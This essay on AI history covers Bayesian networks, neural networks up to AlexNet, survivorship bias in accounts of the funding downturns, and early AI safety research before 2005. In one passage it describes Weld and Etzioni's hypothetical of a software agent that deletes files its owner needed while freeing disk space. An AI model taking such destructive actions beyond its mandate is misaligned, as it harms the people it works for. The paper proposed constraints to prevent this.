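Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* in 1988, as the market for expert systems was collapsing. Expert systems had often handled uncertainty by attaching a confidence score to each rule and combining the scores by a formula. This could give badly wrong answers when two causes explained the same evidence. If a burglar alarm rings, a burglary becomes more likely. If the radio then reports an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm,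 a burglary becomes less likely. A rule that goes only from alarm to burglary cannot account for the earthquake.

Probability theory handles this correctly, but many AI researchers had thought it impractical because it seemed to need too many numbers. A complete description of 20 yes-or-no facts requires a probability for every combination, or 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers. Pearl's solution was to draw a network in which each fact is linked only to those that directly influence it. The probability of any combination is then a product:

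P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The "parents" of a fact are the facts with arrows leading to it. If none of the 20 facts has more than three parents, the network needs at most 20 × 2³ = 160 numbers. A doctor or engineer could supply that many, and anyone who disagreed could point to a particular arrow or number. Calculations on large, densely connected networks could still take impractically long.

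Pearl's Bayesian networks made AI more rigorous, but he had developed most of the ideas before the bust. He introduced the name in 1985, and researchers held the first workshop on uncertainty in AI that summer, when expert-systems companies were still attracting investors. Other mathematical foundations of machine learning also predate the bust. In 1984, Leslie Valiant published his theory of what a program can learn from a limited number of examples. Vladimir Vapnik had begun his theory of learning in the Soviet Union decades before he joined Bell Labs in 1990.

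The bust may have helped these ideas spread. After expert systems disappointed their buyers, researchers had less to lose by trying something else, and students choosing a subject had less reason to learn the old methods. This would explain why probabilistic methods caught on when they did, but not where they came from.

### Neural networks from the mid-1990s to 2012

Interest in neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, rose and fell at different times from interest in the rest of AI. It revived in the late 1980s, just as expert systems failed, after researchers popularised a way of training networks with several layers. It faded in the later 1990s because the networks were slow to train, needed a lot of trial and error, and weren't guaranteed to reach the best solution. Many researchers preferred support vector machines, which were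 based on Vapnik's theory, performed well and came with mathematical guarantees. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), most of the field considered deep networks, those with many layers, impractical and theoretically inelegant.

Neural networks had lost out to other machine learning methods, which was partly why their supporters were short of money and students. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that brings scientists together in long-running programmes, had supported Geoffrey Hinton since his move to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it began a programme on neural computation, which Hinton led and whose members included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. By most accounts the programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Canada's national science funder also gave professors small grants for basic research without expecting a product.

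In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues described a way to train a deep network one layer at a time. Their network got 1.25% of the 10,000 test images wrong on MNIST, a shared collection of handwritten digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine, a difference of 15 images. The standard error of each score was about 0.11 percentage points by the formula given earlier, so the gap could easily have been chance. The common test was fair, but the results gave almost no sign that one of these methods would soon perform far better than the other.

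The difference appeared when researchers had more computing power and data. In 2012 Hinton's group entered a deep network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images. AlexNet's error rate was over ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Koch and Peterson consider its design nearly identical to one LeCun had built in 1989. The main change was running it on graphics chips, which allowed the network to have 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000.

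Some work was delayed or abandoned. American banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques in the 1990s, but his group broke up when its owner, AT&T, split into separate companies, and he spent several years on image compression. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network with a long-lasting memory in 1997, but companies did not widely adopt it for speech and translation until the 2010s. An unknown number of students chose more fashionable subjects.

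More money would probably not have brought AlexNet forward by many years, because for most of the lean period a grant for neural networks could not easily have bought what was missing. Andrew Ng and his students showed in the late 2000s that graphics chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. Once both existed, Hinton's group needed only two ordinary graphics cards and about a week to train its network.

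### Cheaper computers and remembered successes

Faster computers explain much of the turn to statistics, whether or not a winter contributed. The kind of statistical model that won DARPA's first contest had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering", largely because computers were too slow and digital recordings too few to train it well. *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* (2018) credits growing computing power and data for progress in AI engineering that continued through both winters. Many of the leaders worked at IBM, Bell Labs and BBN, rather than at the poor laboratories that should have led if scarcity had been the main cause.

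Hindsight also flatters the lean years. Suppose researchers pursue 20 unfashionable ideas through a downturn, and each has a 10% chance of proving important later. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If one or two of 20 ideas from the lean years later succeed, historians will almost always find a small, stubborn group that succeeded, even if its patience did nothing to improve its chances. They are less likely to write about the other 18 or 19 ideas. Neural networks are famous because they succeeded, but the common-sense project Cyc also survived for decades with committed staff and had much less influence.

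The lean years do seem to have had one advantage, which is that researchers explored a wider range of ideas. While computing power and data were limited, several methods performed about equally well, and researchers also valued methods that were easy to explain or needed few examples. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates from 90,000 papers and found that work on neural networks grew rapidly after 2012, while work on other methods stayed level. They blame large technology companies and also the shared benchmarks that had earlier made research more careful, because the safest way to publish was to improve slightly on the method with the best score.

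There is little evidence that scarcity by itself makes research better. Shared tests came from a rich company and spread because a government agency insisted on them. The mathematics mostly came from before the bust. Neural network research survived on small grants that, unlike DARPA's, did not depend on winning. A donor who wants more careful safety research could ask for shared tests without waiting for a crash, but only for the part of alignment research where success can be measured.

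### Concern about safety before 2005

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote the best-known early criticism of AI from inside the field. In the 1960s he had built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed that people confided in it. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers should not do certain jobs even if they can, such as those of a judge or a therapist, because those jobs require human understanding and respect. He opposed the Defense Department's speech research because machines that understood speech would make it much easier to monitor conversations. He also warned that people were coming to rely on programs so large that nobody understood them.

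Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* became a classic of computer ethics, though John McCarthy gave it a hostile review. Weizenbaum wanted people to refrain from certain uses of computers. He did not propose a technical way to make AI systems safe, so the book gave other researchers no experiments to continue.

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington made a technical proposal in a 1994 conference paper, *The First Law of Robotics*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They were building software agents that planned and carried out tasks on a computer. An agent told to free disk space might delete files that its owner needed and had never backed up.

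They proposed two kinds of instruction to prevent this. Suppose the agent's plan has n steps, w₀ is the state of the world at the start, and wⱼ is its state after step j. For a condition C that the owner cares about:

dont-disturb(C): if C is true in w₀, it must be true in every wⱼ from w₁ to wₙ

restore(C): if C is true in w₀, it must be true again in wₙ

The conditions apply to each file or other object separately. If C is "this file is private", the agent may not make any private file public, but it doesn't have to hide one that was already public. The first instruction overrides the agent's goal, so the agent must refuse a task it cannot do safely. The second is for tidying up, so an agent may, for example, unpack a compressed file to search it as long as it packs it again afterwards.

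The agent could check a plan against these conditions before acting only if it knew the exact state of the world and the exact effect of every step, and if nothing else changed in the meantime. People also had to write down everything they wanted left alone. Weld and Etzioni knew they had not solved the problem of defining harm, and subtitled the paper "a call to arms".

Few people answered it in the 1990s. In 2000, Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory published related work on checking that an agent still behaves acceptably after learning something new. The problem became prominent only in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, included "negative side effects" among its five topics. The paper dealt with agents that learn from rewards, for which a list of logical conditions is not enough.

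Medicine had a more practical tradition, since a wrong answer could kill a patient. In 1979 a Stanford team published a blind trial of MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics. Outside specialists judged 65% of its recommendations for meningitis patients acceptable, slightly more than for any of the Stanford doctors in the comparison. In the 1990s John Fox and his colleagues at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London drew general safety rules from existing cancer treatment plans. One rule was to avoid a second treatment that would worsen a known side effect of the first. Fox and Subrata Das collected this work in a book, *Safe and Sound*, in 2000. A cancer charity funded Fox's group, which partly protected it from swings in AI funding.

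In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who had made money from an internet company. It originally aimed to build superhuman AI sooner. Yudkowsky soon became more worried that such an AI might not share human values, and the institute turned to that problem. For its first few years it had hardly any paid researchers, and its limited funding came from the dot-com boom.

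Nobody has counted how many people did this kind of work. A generous guess, including the medical projects, is the equivalent of an average of five to ten full-time researchers from 1988 through 2004, or 85 to 170 person-years in total. The roughly 1,100 people who worked on AI safety in 2025 could do as much in one or two months.

Researchers probably neglected safety mainly because AI systems could do so little. The systems usually went wrong by failing at their task, which researchers treated as a performance problem. Weld and Etzioni had to imagine most of the agents they wanted to restrain. Funders did not ask for safety research either, and people who avoided the words "artificial intelligence" on their grant applications had a good reason not to warn that AI might become too powerful.

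Little safety research was done during booms before 2005 either, so scarce money cannot be the whole explanation for how little was done in the lean years. Some people did give warnings during booms. In the early 1980s, for instance, a new group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility criticised DARPA's plans to use AI in weapons. Still, people had nearly two decades during the long downturn to prepare for stronger AI, and almost nobody did. If a winter began in 2026, there would at least be far more safety researchers at the start, with more capable models to study.
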